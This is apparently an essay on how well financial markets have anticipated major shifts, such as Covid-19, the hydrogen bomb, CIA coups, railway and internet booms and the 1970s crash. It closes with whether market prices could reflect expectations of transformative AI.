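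In investors' defense, the outcome was still uncertain. SARS had infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it, and by mid-February 2020 China's reported new cases were falling in most provinces. Investors also had no useful precedent for the cost. Newspapers had not attributed any of the largest daily movements in US shares between 1900 and 2019 to a pandemic, even during the 1918 influenza.

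There is also good evidence that prices followed real news about the disease. Alfaro and colleagues linked share returns to unexpected changes in epidemiological models' forecasts of infections, according to *Volatility and the Cross-Section of Real Estate Equity Returns during Covid-19*. *The COVID‐19 risk in the Chinese option market* reports that traders in China paid more for protection against a crash as cases and deaths rose.

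But investors can follow the news closely and still underprice a risk. Shares of firms that traded with China fell early, which shows that investors had read about the virus. They probably underestimated how far it would spread. If they had given a pandemic a substantial probability in early February, part of the market's fall would have come before the Italian lockdown.

They also seem to have reacted too slowly once the fall began. VIX futures pay according to the level of the VIX on a later date. Because they pay well in a crash, buyers usually accept a price above the best forecast of that level, as they would for insurance. *Volatility markets underreacted to the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Cheng, 2020) found that in late February and early March 2020 the futures were priced below statistical forecasts made at the time. Anyone who bought them in late February and held them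 through March made a large profit. The published version adds that the price stayed below the forecast until mid-April.

Ordinary caution about risk can't explain this, because cautious investors would have paid more for crash protection, not less. A single episode could still be luck, and no statistical model had been tested in a modern pandemic, but Cheng reports that trading on the same signal has been profitable more generally. The market's reaction is best described as quick but incomplete, and it followed a month in which investors gave a pandemic too low a probability.

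### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. His colleagues refused to tell him which metal was used in the new hydrogen bomb, so he compared the share prices of companies that produced lithium, beryllium, thorium and other candidates. One lithium producer's shares had risen sharply, and he concluded in a memorandum that the metal was lithium. He was right, and the head of RAND made him withdraw the memorandum.

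No copy of the original study survives, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the evidence from daily prices in the *Wall Street Journal*. The United States first tested a lithium-fueled hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on March 1, 1954.

| Company | Candidate metal | Price, Dec. 31, 1953 | Price, Feb. 26, 1954 | Gain before the test | Gain in all of 1954 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
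| Lithium Corp. of America | Lithium | $5.125 | $8.875 | 73% | 461% |
| Beryllium Corp. | Beryllium | $24.75 | $27.25 | 10% | 64% |
| American Smelting | Thallium | $28.00 | $28.625 | 2% | 61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | $14.50 | $12.75 | −12% | 62% |

Lithium Corporation's shares clearly stood out before the hydrogen bomb test. By March 12, when journalists still expected the test to happen later, the shares had risen a further 24 percent. On March 14 the *New York Times* reported that the test had already taken place, and by March 23 the shares had gained 48 percent since the test.

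The details of Alchian's story fit the price data less well. He remembered the price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and said he wrote the memorandum in January. In Newhard's data, the price was $3.50 in mid-September and $5.125 at the end of the year, and it did not reach $13 until March 23. Alchian either relied on a much smaller rise than he remembered or wrote after the test.

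Lithium's role was also less secret than the story suggests. On January 28, 1954, the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb" and named Lithium Corporation as one of three producers. The company's shares gained 49 percent that month, and some of the gain may have followed the article. Ordinary business news may also have contributed, since on November 30 the company had reported nine-month profits of $113,071, up from $16,446 a year earlier. The two explanations overlap if the weapons program was already adding to demand for lithium. By 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission was taking more than half of all lithium production.

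In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) tested whether the rise in late 1953 was larger than chance would produce. Compared with the company's average return from January to July, its cumulative return became unusually high in mid-November, about two weeks before the earnings report, and mostly stayed so until mid-December. But the result depends on the comparison period. Ending the period in June weakens the result, and adding the last nine months of 1954 removes nearly all significant results before the end of March. The second check may be too strict, because the bomb probably affected the share price in those months too.

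Even with perfect data, this would be a single case. If prices contained no information, someone who picked the best performer among four companies would still be right a quarter of the time. The case also suffers from selection bias, because the story would have been forgotten if the economist had picked beryllium.

### Shares and secret coups

*Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) provides much stronger evidence that secret information can affect prices. It examines CIA operations against the governments of Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile between 1952 and 1973, and follows companies that had lost property to these governments and could expect to recover it if the governments fell.

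From declassified documents they took the dates of 22 secret events, mostly decisions to approve, fund or cancel a coup. They measured each company's exposure as the value of its expropriated assets divided by its earlier stock market value, and then estimated

daily return = normal return + γ × exposure × event + error

The event variable is 1 in the days after a decision that made a coup more likely, −1 after one that made it less likely, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying γ by the number of days gives the total effect on a company that had lost everything, which was 9.4 percent over four days (standard error 2.7) and 13.4 percent over sixteen days.

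Real companies had lost much less. The four-day gain was about 1.6 percent at the average exposure of 18 percent. The gain was 2.3 percent for the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, 2.4 percent for United Fruit in Guatemala, and 7.6 percent for the Belgian mining company Union Minière in Congo.

Gains this small could easily come from other news, so Dube and colleagues ran several checks. Prices showed no trend before the decisions. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved all the dates forward or backward by 5 to 40 days. It remained when they dropped all days when the *New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader. Similar companies in the same industries did not gain. After secret decisions to call off a coup, the shares of a fully exposed company would have fallen by 11.7 percent in four days. A general rise in the shares, or an expectation that the government would fall,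 can't easily explain that reversal.

Most of the gain came before the coups. In Iran, each of three authorizations added an estimated 13.6 percent to the value of a fully exposed company over thirteen days, for a total of 47 percent (1.136³ = 1.47). The first day of the new government added 7 percent, so the authorizations contributed 47/(47 + 7), or about 87 percent of the gain. Across all four successful coups, the share was roughly three-quarters. The first authorization in Iran came eight weeks before the coup began, and in Guatemala the CIA director approved the final plan six months ahead.

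The study's main weakness is that most of the effect comes from Congo, Guatemala and Iran, with one company in each. The effect in Chile was small and statistically insignificant, and there was none in Cuba. Traders may have learned nothing new from the secret approval of the Cuban invasion, because newspapers had already reported so much about American plans, or they may have expected it to fail. The sample also leaves out operations whose planning documents are still classified.

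Dube and colleagues could not identify who traded, but leaks would not be surprising. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during most of these operations, had been a director of United Fruit. Anglo-Iranian's managers met the CIA officer Kermit Roosevelt, who later wrote that the company had proposed the coup in Iran. Prices kept rising for about two weeks after a typical authorization, so the information probably spread gradually from a small group.

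### How private knowledge reaches a price

The people who knew about a coup had an unusually good opportunity to trade. They knew that a government had made a decision, which company would gain, and that they would probably profit within months. They only had to buy that company's shares, and a few buyers could move the price.

In January 2020 doctors and epidemiologists knew more about the virus than most traders did, but none of them knew how the outbreak would end, so acting on their concerns meant betting on a disputed forecast. That uncertainty was probably the main obstacle, since the bet would be settled soon and options offered a large reward for being right. Individual share prices were again more informative than the index, because shares in firms that traded with China fell while the market as a whole was still rising.

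Evidence from the Cold War may overstate how easily secrets leak into prices today. Newhard notes that a US federal court ruled only in 1966 that people could not trade on inside information. The law now restricts, for example, AI laboratory employees who know what unreleased models can do. Also, none of these cases involved a secret about an event decades away, which people would be much less tempted to trade on because of the long wait.

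## Technological revolutions

Promoters of a new technology usually want publicity, so secrecy explains little about how markets price it. Investors have to judge whether the technology will matter, how soon, and which companies will keep the profits.

### British railways in the 1830s and 1840s

Britain's first modern passenger line, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened in 1830, and a boom in railway shares followed in 1835 and 1836. When prices collapsed, shareholders had already committed to fund construction in instalments, and they kept paying for about six years. According to *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010), by January 1840 they had put £18.0 million into a group of major lines, excluding the three most successful, and the stock market valued those lines at only £14.9 million. The low prices of the late 1830s badly undervalued the railways. Someone who had bought one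 original share in the London and South Western Railway, and every later share it offered to its holders, had invested £95.50 by the end of 1843 and owned shares worth £172. By late 1844 the holding paid 9.7 percent a year on the money invested, when government bonds yielded 3 percent.

That success encouraged a much larger boom, the Railway Mania. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell 2012) uses weekly prices and dividends for the railways already running in 1843 and for 22 other large companies. Railway shares rose 72 percent between January 1843 and August 1845, but by the end of 1850 they were 27 percent below their starting point. With dividends included, railway shareholders gained about 7 percent in eight years, compared with 57 percent for shareholders in the other companies. Railway dividends peaked nearly two years after share prices, rising from an average of 4.4 percent of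 paid-up capital in early 1843 to 7.3 percent in July 1847, and then fell to 2.9 percent by the end of 1850.

Campbell used these data to measure how far ahead investors could predict dividend growth. If they expected a company's dividend to grow, they should have paid a high price relative to its current dividend, so a low dividend yield should have preceded fast growth. It did so for the first two years. A railway whose yield was a tenth lower than usual, say 3.6 percent instead of 4, had about 9 percent more dividend growth over the next year and 2 percent more the year after. In the fourth and fifth years the relationship reversed.

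He also compared railways with the other companies in each of 417 weeks. Based on current dividends, railways looked significantly overpriced in 80 weeks. That number fell to zero when he accounted for actual dividend growth over the next two years, but it was 41 when he accounted for six years. Campbell concludes that investors were shortsighted but rational, because they priced railways consistently with other companies given what they expected.

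The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko thinks investors in British railways in the 1840s ignored simple arithmetic. The railways had revenue of £6 million in 1845. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), he calculates that investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, which was more than a tenth of the country's GDP and as much as the entire tax burden. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Promoters forecast each line's revenue from existing road and canal traffic, a method that had worked very well in the 1830s, but hardly anyone asked whether there would be enough traffic for all the lines together.

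*The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012) gives figures that show how this affected returns. Promoters said new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in annual revenue of £2,000 a mile. The lines cost 50 to 100 percent more than that and mostly brought in between £1,000 and £1,500. One company, the East Anglian Railway, had expected to keep 63 percent of its revenue as profit. At that margin, the promised figures give a 6.3 percent return on capital, and the midpoints of the actual figures give 2.2 percent.

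The disagreement is partly about what investors could have known when prices peaked on August 8, 1845. Campbell points out that potato blight, which led to famine and a downturn, was first reported only that September, and that new railway proposals peaked in November. But in its 1845 session Parliament had already authorized 2,700 miles of new line, more than the existing network, and *The Economist* had been warning about the scale of construction since April. Campbell's tests also don't show whether two years was a sensible horizon. At a yield of 4 percent, two years of dividends return only 8 percent of the purchase price, so the rest of a share's value depended on later years, which investors judged badly.

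Inexperience doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner used records of who bought shares and found very few naive investors. Railway insiders invested large sums of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors.

Investors in Britain's railways were right about how big the network would become, but they expected it decades too early. Odlyzko estimates that enthusiasts expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850. The network reached 24,000 miles only in the early 1920s. In the meantime, travelers and shippers gained more from the railways than most shareholders did. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that railways were an honor to the age but "commercially, they are great failures."

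### Patents and share prices in the 1920s

During the 1920s electricity, cars and radio spread through the American economy. The crash of 1929 gave the decade a reputation for foolish optimism, which can be tested by looking at the prices of companies with valuable inventions. Economists commonly divide a company's market value this way:

market value = q × (physical capital + γ × knowledge capital)

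Knowledge capital is a measure of the company's patents, q measures how highly investors value companies in general, and γ is the value they put on a unit of knowledge relative to a unit of buildings and machines. A general fall in share prices lowers q, while γ falls if investors decide they have overrated new technology in particular.

Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, studied American companies from 1910 to 1939. Investors valued knowledge capital much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and they responded to the quality of the inventions. The 1929 crash did not significantly lower the value of knowledge capital relative to physical capital. Investors had therefore priced technology with some care, and their disastrous mistake was about the economy as a whole.

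Companies that joined the stock market in the 1920s did well in the long run. Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, reports that they were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998, far more than companies listed in any earlier decade. He thinks the overvaluation of the late 1920s was modest and mainly affected older companies. But the 1998 value doesn't measure the return on shares bought in 1929, because it includes money that shareholders put in later. Anyone who bought at the peak also had to endure losing most of their investment first.

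### The internet, 1995–2002

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, was at about 750 at the start of 1995. It peaked at 5,049 on March 10, 2000, and fell 78 percent to 1,114 by October 9, 2002. It did not return to its peak until 2015. But someone who bought in early 1995 and held through the crash was still 48 percent ahead at its low, before dividends.

Investors in the boom correctly believed that internet use would grow enormously, but many greatly overestimated the speed. Executives at WorldCom, a telecommunications company, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was about doubling each year. Over five years, traffic would grow 300,000-fold at the first rate and 32-fold at the second. Companies planned networks for the faster rate. Odlyzko names long-distance fiber networks in the United States and mobile spectrum licenses in Europe as the two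 worst real investments of the period, each costing on the order of $100 billion.

Picking the winners was just as hard. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who were about to found Google, argued in a conference paper that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against their users. Yahoo, whose shares were among the most popular of the boom, considered search so unimportant that it paid other companies, eventually including Google, to provide it. Google later made a fortune from search advertising, but its shares were not publicly traded until 2004. Amazon was already listed, and its shares lost more than 90 percent of their value between late 1999 and late 2001.

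### Did the crash of 1973–74 anticipate computers?

A stock market index leaves out companies that have not yet listed, and these may gain the most from a new technology. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, used this to explain a long slump in American share prices. The listed market was worth 113 percent of GDP in 1968 and 45 percent in 1974. It stayed near that level for about a decade, then climbed to 132 percent by 1996.

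For example, suppose established companies earn $5 a year and investors require a 5 percent return, so the companies are worth $100. Investors then learn that in ten years a new technology will double total profits to $10 a year. The established companies will be slow to adopt it and will keep only $2, while new companies that are still private will earn $8.

| | Before the news | Just after the news | Year 10, before new companies list | Year 10, after they list |
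| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established companies | $100 | $63 | $40 | $40 |
| New companies on the stock market | $0 | $0 | $0 | $160 |
| **Stock market total** | **$100** | **$63** | **$40** | **$200** |
| All companies, listed or private | $100 | $161 | $200 | $200 |

The stock market falls 37 percent on the day of the news, although the news is good and profits won't change for ten years. It keeps falling as the old companies' remaining profitable years run out, then rises sharply when the new companies list. An economist who looked only at the index would conclude that investors were pessimistic throughout the 1970s.

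*The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) concludes that investors foresaw the change in the early 1970s. Several facts fit this account. Intel had developed its second microprocessor by late 1972. Jovanovic reports that companies already trading in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the market's rise from 1981 to 1996. He and Hobijn found that share prices fell furthest in 1973 and 1974 in the industries that used information technology most intensively. Consumption also rose, as it should if people felt richer than the stock market implied.

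An obvious alternative is the oil crisis that began in October 1973. Real energy prices rose 80 percent from 1973 to 1974 while the value of companies fell 40 percent, according to *Energy, the Stock Market and the Putty-Clay Investment Model*. Many economists have argued that expensive energy made much existing equipment not worth running, which would lower the value of its owners. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, add that the crisis spurred companies to develop energy-saving technology, which would make their older equipment obsolete.

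Jovanovic replies that oil was too small a share of costs to have much effect on dividends, and that shares in oil-intensive industries did no worse than others. He also argues that an oil shock should reduce current profits more than distant ones, so share prices should have fallen by less than profits. Instead, the S&P 500's price-to-earnings ratio fell from 19.5 to 7.5 in two years. The second jump in oil prices, from 1979 to 1981, caused no comparable crash.

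But the computer explanation also has a serious problem. Peralta-Alva's *Can technological change explain the stock market collapse of 1974?* calculates that technological news large enough to explain the fall should also have doubled investment and produced strong growth in output and consumption. No such boom followed. Jovanovic also cites no documents from 1973 in which investors worried about microprocessors, so the case fails the test's requirement to compare prices with contemporary opinion. Rising inflation and a deep recession could also explain the fall. Investors may have anticipated the computer age, but the evidence is too weak to count the crash as a success for the market. The model is more useful as a warning that a stock index can fall while investors expect a technological revolution.

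### How a rational boom can look like a bubble

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi describe how the shares of innovative companies can soar and crash without anyone making a mistake. In their model, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be. Companies try it on a small scale, investors learn from the results, and if these are good enough the whole economy adopts it.

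While the technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt only the companies that use it. Investors can spread that risk by owning many other shares, so they demand little compensation for it. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, its failure would make everyone poorer, so the discount factor is higher if the technology disappoints than if it succeeds.

In the following example a share eventually pays $200 if the technology is highly productive and $20 if it isn't.

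| | Early trial | Trial after good results | Economy-wide adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that it is highly productive | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Discount factor if it is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Discount factor if it isn't | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Average payoff | $74 | $128 | $146 |
| Share price | $70.30 | $121.60 | $82.00 |

Good results first raise the price by 73 percent. Even better results then lead the economy to adopt the technology, and the price falls by a third even though the average payoff has risen. Adoption comes as a surprise in this example, but in the model its probability rises gradually, and the price starts to fall once the growing risk outweighs the better profit prospects.

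An investor could not have profited from knowing this pattern, because nobody knew in advance that the technology would pass its trial. Historians mostly study the technologies that passed. These had a run of good results before adoption, so their share prices rose and then fell, which looks predictable only in hindsight.

Pástor and Veronesi argued in an earlier paper on the Nasdaq that uncertainty can also raise prices directly during the trial. If dividends grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by (r − g). With r at 8 percent and g certain to be 3 percent, the share is worth 20 times the dividend. If g is equally likely to be 0 or 6 percent, the share is worth an average of (12.5 + 50)/2, or about 31 times the dividend, even though average growth is the same. The price falls if investors then learn that growth will be slow,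 but that does not mean they were wrong to pay 31 times the dividend.

Pástor and Veronesi find support for their 2009 model in early American railroads and in internet shares, but the British Railway Mania fits it poorly. Campbell notes that, under the model, the volatility and beta of railway shares should have peaked when prices bottomed in April 1850. But volatility peaked in 1845 and 1848, and beta rose in 1844 and 1845. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, also found little evidence for this type of explanation in daily prices. Railway dividends fell by more than half after 1847, which is enough to explain the size of the shares' losses without a change in the discount factor.

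The model remains a possible explanation for part of the internet boom, but share prices alone can't distinguish it from plain overoptimism.

### Long-term interest rates during growth accelerations

If people expect to be much richer, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so theory suggests that long-term real interest rates should rise before or during a growth acceleration. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022*, examined the longest record of these rates and found no lasting upward break at the Industrial Revolution. They found that rates have fluctuated around a trend that declines by 1 to 2 percentage points per century, and that the only consistent turning points in their tests are the Black Death and a wave of government defaults in 1557. They conclude that productivity growth is not a convincing explanation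 of real rates over long periods.

This is weaker evidence against the theory than it sounds, because the Industrial Revolution was slow. British income per person rose only 1.7-fold between 1760 and 1840 (Wachter and Wachter 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*), which is less than 0.7 percent a year. Even if real interest rates had risen one percentage point for each point of growth, they would have risen by at most 0.7 points. The long downward trend in rates would have lowered them by about 0.8 to 1.6 points over the same eighty years, and heavy government borrowing for wars moved them by more than that. By the end of 1844, with the railway boom well under way, the British government could borrow at 3 percent.

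The United States grew faster, with income per person rising 2.4-fold between 1870 and 1920, or about 1.8 percent a year. But unexpected inflation after 1896 cut the real return on railroad bonds by nearly 5 percentage points, which would have hidden any plausible effect of growth. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China later grew by 8 to 10 percent a year for decades. Those accelerations were large enough for a good test, but most of these governments controlled interest rates and restricted foreign investment, so their bond yields are weak evidence of what investors expected.

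The internet boom is the only one of these episodes in which US investors could trade inflation-protected bonds (TIPS). The ten-year TIPS yield rose from about 3.4 percent in early 1997 to 4.3 percent in early 2000, then fell to about 2.4 percent by the start of 2003. These movements fit rising and then fading hopes for growth, but the Federal Reserve also raised short-term rates in 1999 and 2000 and cut them sharply afterwards, and TIPS were new and thinly traded. There is therefore no clean historical example of a free bond market facing a very large acceleration in growth, and the lack of a rise in rates during the Industrial Revolution can't show how bond prices would behave before such an acceleration.

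### Timing and winners

Share prices provide better evidence than interest rates. In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) examined more than a million patents and found that during bubbles an innovation raised its owner's share price by 40 percent more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices hardly moved, although the innovation hurt their profits.

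Investors can correctly estimate a technology's importance and still overprice the companies developing it, because they disagree about which will win. Suppose ten companies compete for a market worth $100 billion that only one will capture. If each has a 10 percent chance, each is worth $10 billion. But suppose each company has its own enthusiasts, who give it a 20 percent chance and buy most of its shares, while skeptics don't bet against it. Each company then sells for $20 billion, and together they sell for $200 billion, twice what everyone agrees the market is worth. Good news about one company excites its own enthusiasts without discouraging those of its rivals.

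After the credit booms that preceded banking crises, bank shares returned less on average than safe assets. By contrast, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review that finds "localized bubble dynamics" in AI shares, cites evidence that a sharp rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower average returns. This is because some booms that look excessive pay off, as the railways of the 1830s did, and investors who always stayed away would have missed those gains.

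In the railway and internet booms, investors recognized the technology's importance early but misjudged how soon its profits would come and who would receive them. The evidence from the 1920s is clearer for early recognition than for misjudged profits, because investors seem to have valued good patents sensibly and mainly failed to foresee the depression. These examples make investors look more perceptive than they were, because they include only technologies that turned out to be important. Investors also bid up fuel-cell shares in 2000 and 3D-printing shares in 2013, and neither technology has yet transformed an economy.

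## What separates the shifts markets foresaw from those they missed

The table below compares the main historical cases, ordered roughly from most to least clearly foreseen. The "kind of error" column records whether investors misjudged an event's probability, effect or timing. A dated trigger is a decision or deadline, expected within months, that would show who was right. The payoff is clear if an investor who foresaw the event would have known what to buy or sell.

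| Case | Asset | Lead time | Kind of error | Precedent | Dated trigger | Tradable payoff | Spread of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq war, 2003 | Event contract, oil, US shares | 4–6 months | Perhaps effect | Gulf War, 1991 | Yes, contract expiry | Clear | Public |
| Secret coups, 1953–73 | Shares of expropriated companies | Weeks to months | None evident | Few | Yes, but secret | Clear | A few insiders |
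| Second World War | Bonds, pound, gold in London | 1–3 years | Effect on shares | First World War | No | Partly clear | Public |
| Invasion of Denmark and Norway, 1940 | Government bonds | 7 months or more | None evident | Attacks on neighbors | No | Clear | Public |
| Hydrogen bomb test, 1954 | Lithium producer's shares | Up to 3 months, cause uncertain | None evident | None | Yes, but secret | Clear | Insiders, some press |
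| End of US slavery, 1865 | Prices of enslaved people | Up to 5 years, cause disputed | Unclear | Abolition elsewhere | No | Clear | Public |
| British railways, 1840s | Railway shares | Saw importance early | Timing, profits | Boom of the 1830s | No | Winners unclear | Public |
| Internet, 1995–2002 | Technology shares | Saw importance early | Timing, profits | Railways, radio | No | Winners unclear | Public |
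| European currency crisis, 1992 | Interest rates | 3 weeks | Probability | Earlier realignments | None for a devaluation | Clear | Mostly public |
| First World War | Government bonds | Days to 3 weeks | Probability | Smaller wars | Only in the last week | Clear | Public |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Government bonds | At most 6 weeks, slight | Probability | Annexation of Crimea | No, but official warnings | Clear | Public warnings, secret evidence |
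| Covid-19, 2020 | Shares, options | None before Italy's outbreak | Probability | SARS, 1918 influenza | No | Clear | Public but technical |
| US mortgage crisis, 2007–08 | Insurance on mortgage securities | None before house prices fell | Probability | Crashes abroad | No | Clear | Public data, few specialists |
| Crises after credit booms | Bank shares | None during the boom | Probability | Many | No | Clear but slow | Public |
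| Great Depression | Shares, commodity futures | None before 1929 | Effect | Milder slumps | No | Clear | Public |
| Inflation after 1896 | Bonds | None | Probability, effect | Earlier gold rushes | No | Clear but slow | Public |
| Inflation after 1965 | Ten-year Treasury notes | None | Effect | Mostly wartime | No | Clear but slow | Public |

The cases in this table are hand-picked, so they can't be used to compute a success rate. The table leaves out false alarms and cases that can't be judged either way, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and several entries are judgments made in hindsight. It is still useful for testing explanations, because a condition that supposedly produces foresight should be rare among the misses.

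### Which conditions helped

Precedents did not always help investors foresee a shift. London investors in the 1930s remembered what war had done to bonds and sold early, but bank shareholders overpaid even though they had dozens of earlier credit booms to learn from. Personal memory may explain the difference. Many people trading in 1938 had lost money after 1914, while most earlier banking crises had happened in another country or generation.

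A dated trigger fits the record better as an explanation. Traders who bet on war with Iraq knew their contract would expire within months, so they would soon collect or lose. Nordic bonds before 1940 are an exception, because their yields rose after attacks on other countries even though investors had no date to bet on. Urgency alone was not enough before the invasion of Ukraine, when bond investors gave little weight to official warnings of an imminent attack.

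A clear payoff also helped markets foresee a shift. Traders who learned of a planned coup knew which company would gain, while investors in railways and internet companies could not be sure who would profit. But the mortgage crisis had about as clear a payoff as any event in the table, and insurance on the riskier mortgage securities still stayed cheap throughout 2006.

Wide access to information is neither necessary nor sufficient for markets to foresee a shift. Prices reflected public news about Iraq. They also moved when coup plans were secret, and hardly moved when much of the early evidence about Covid-19 was public. Investors have to notice public information before it can affect a price. EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, had drugs that shrank tumors in mice. According to Time's *The Hope & The Hype* (1998), an article in the journal *Nature* raised its shares 28 percent to $15.25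 in November 1997. The following May, a front-page newspaper story about largely the same findings sent them past $80, and they ended the week at $33.25. The Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity* (1999) puts the one-day gain at as much as 600 percent.

Markets also anticipate near changes better than distant ones, and the best evidence for this comes from births. A large generation born in 2004 will need more school buses from 2010, so shares in bus makers should rise in 2004. *Demographics and Industry Returns* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2007) tested this idea on 48 American industries, from toys to nursing homes, between 1939 and 2003. Prices already reflected changes in demand due within five years. But where population trends implied one extra percentage point of annual demand growth five to ten years ahead, the industry's shares earned an extra 5 to 10 percentage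 points a year, which suggests that investors were only then noticing the coming change.

DellaVigna and Pollet's preferred explanation is that investors ignore anything more than about five years ahead, which is also the longest horizon of analysts' earnings forecasts. The evidence is weaker than 64 years of data might imply, because populations change slowly and the result is only marginally significant after controlling for conditions common to each year. Still, the explanation fits the railway shares of the 1840s, whose prices predicted dividends about two years ahead. But investors missed Covid-19 when it was only weeks away.

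### Why informed traders may leave a price wrong

The usual reply to such findings is that somebody will correct a wrong price because it is an opportunity, but this leaves out how long a trader may have to wait for the profit and what could happen first. Chow and colleagues estimate that a 3-percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates would take about $1 trillion off the value of US government debt, and they doubt that sharp investors would leave so much money unclaimed.

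Suppose an asset costs $100 today and will cost $140 once other investors recognize what one trader already knows. If that takes a year, the trader earns 40 percent. If it takes ten years, the yearly return is

1.40^(1/10) − 1 = 3.4 percent

before financing costs. A trader who borrowed the $100 at 4 percent would owe $148 by then, and would lose money on a correct forecast.

A loss along the way can also end the trade. If a trader buys a $100 asset with $25 of their own money and $75 of borrowed money, a 20 percent fall in the price leaves them with only $5 of their own. The lender will probably demand more cash or sell the asset, even though the gain from holding it has risen from 40 to 75 percent.

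Professional traders have a further problem because they mostly invest other people's money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from the fact that clients rarely understand a specialist's strategy, so they judge the specialist by recent results. In the paper's example, converted here to dollars, an asset will certainly be worth $100 in the end, but pessimistic investors alone would price it at $70. Specialists spend $20 of clients' money on it, which raises the price to $90. Then the pessimism deepens, and the price without specialists would be $60.

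| | Before pessimism deepens | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $90.00 | $76.36 |
| Specialists' funds | $20.00 | $16.36 |
| Share of the asset they own | 22.2% | 21.4% |
| Gain from holding to the end | 11% | 31% |

The specialists lose $3.03 on the asset, and disappointed clients withdraw another $0.61. The specialists have to sell to repay them, even though the expected profit has nearly tripled. If clients had instead restored the fund to $20, the price would have fallen only to $80. Fear of a forced sale also leads specialists to keep some cash in reserve at the start if they see more than a 35 percent chance that pessimism will deepen. At a 50 percent chance, they invest only $17.43.

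Shleifer and Vishny think something similar happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Funds that specialized in cheap shares bought heavily, prices kept falling, and many of the funds had to sell before the recovery. They expect the problem to be worst for trades that take a long time to pay off. Shares that were cheap relative to their accounting value beat the S&P 500 in only about 60 percent of single years, but did so much more reliably over five-year periods. A manager who could lose clients after one bad year has good reason to avoid that bet.

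Some traders invest their own money, and some funds restrict withdrawals. Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that enough such traders could stop the spiral. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, show that a wrong price can last even then. In their model, a share keeps rising after its price has passed its true value. Informed traders discover this one after another, and none knows whether they are early or late. The price collapses only when enough of them have sold, so each wants to sell just before the others. A trader keeps the share as long as

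chance of a crash in the next month < (g − r) / β

where g is the share's monthly growth, r is the monthly return on a safe asset, and β is the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy. If the share gains 2 percentage points more than the safe asset each month and a crash would cost 40 percent, the limit is 2/40, or 5 percent. A trader who is certain that the share is overpriced will still hold it if the chance of a crash next month is only 4 percent.

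Unexpected news can end the wait because many traders see it at once and sell together, so the price may move far more than the news justifies. In the model, a date that everyone knows in advance does not have this effect, which suggests that dated triggers help mainly by shortening the time until a bet pays. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) applies the same reasoning to traders who must pay to keep a position open. These traders delay correcting a wrong price because they don't know when others will join them.

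Hedge funds behaved much like this during the internet boom. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the holdings of 53 managers from 1998 to 2000. At the peak in March 2000, the managers had 31 percent of their share portfolios in highly priced technology companies, which made up 21 percent of the market. The funds' returns indicate that bets against technology shares did not offset these holdings. Enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the managers' buying, because they tended to sell individual shares before those shares fell, and their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5 percent a quarter.

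Tiger Management held the fewest technology shares of any large manager, and it closed before it could profit from the crash. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's largest fund, knew that the shares were overpriced and bought them anyway. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote his explanation, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," meaning that he had expected the boom to last longer.

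### Payoffs that nobody can collect

*No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a 2023 reply to Chow and colleagues about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), argues that even unlimited patience doesn't help a trader whose profit arrives after money has lost its value. A claim that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives is worthless if everyone will by then be dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters, just as a contract that pays on extinction is worthless. Its owner couldn't sell it earlier either, because nobody would buy it the day before, or the day before that.

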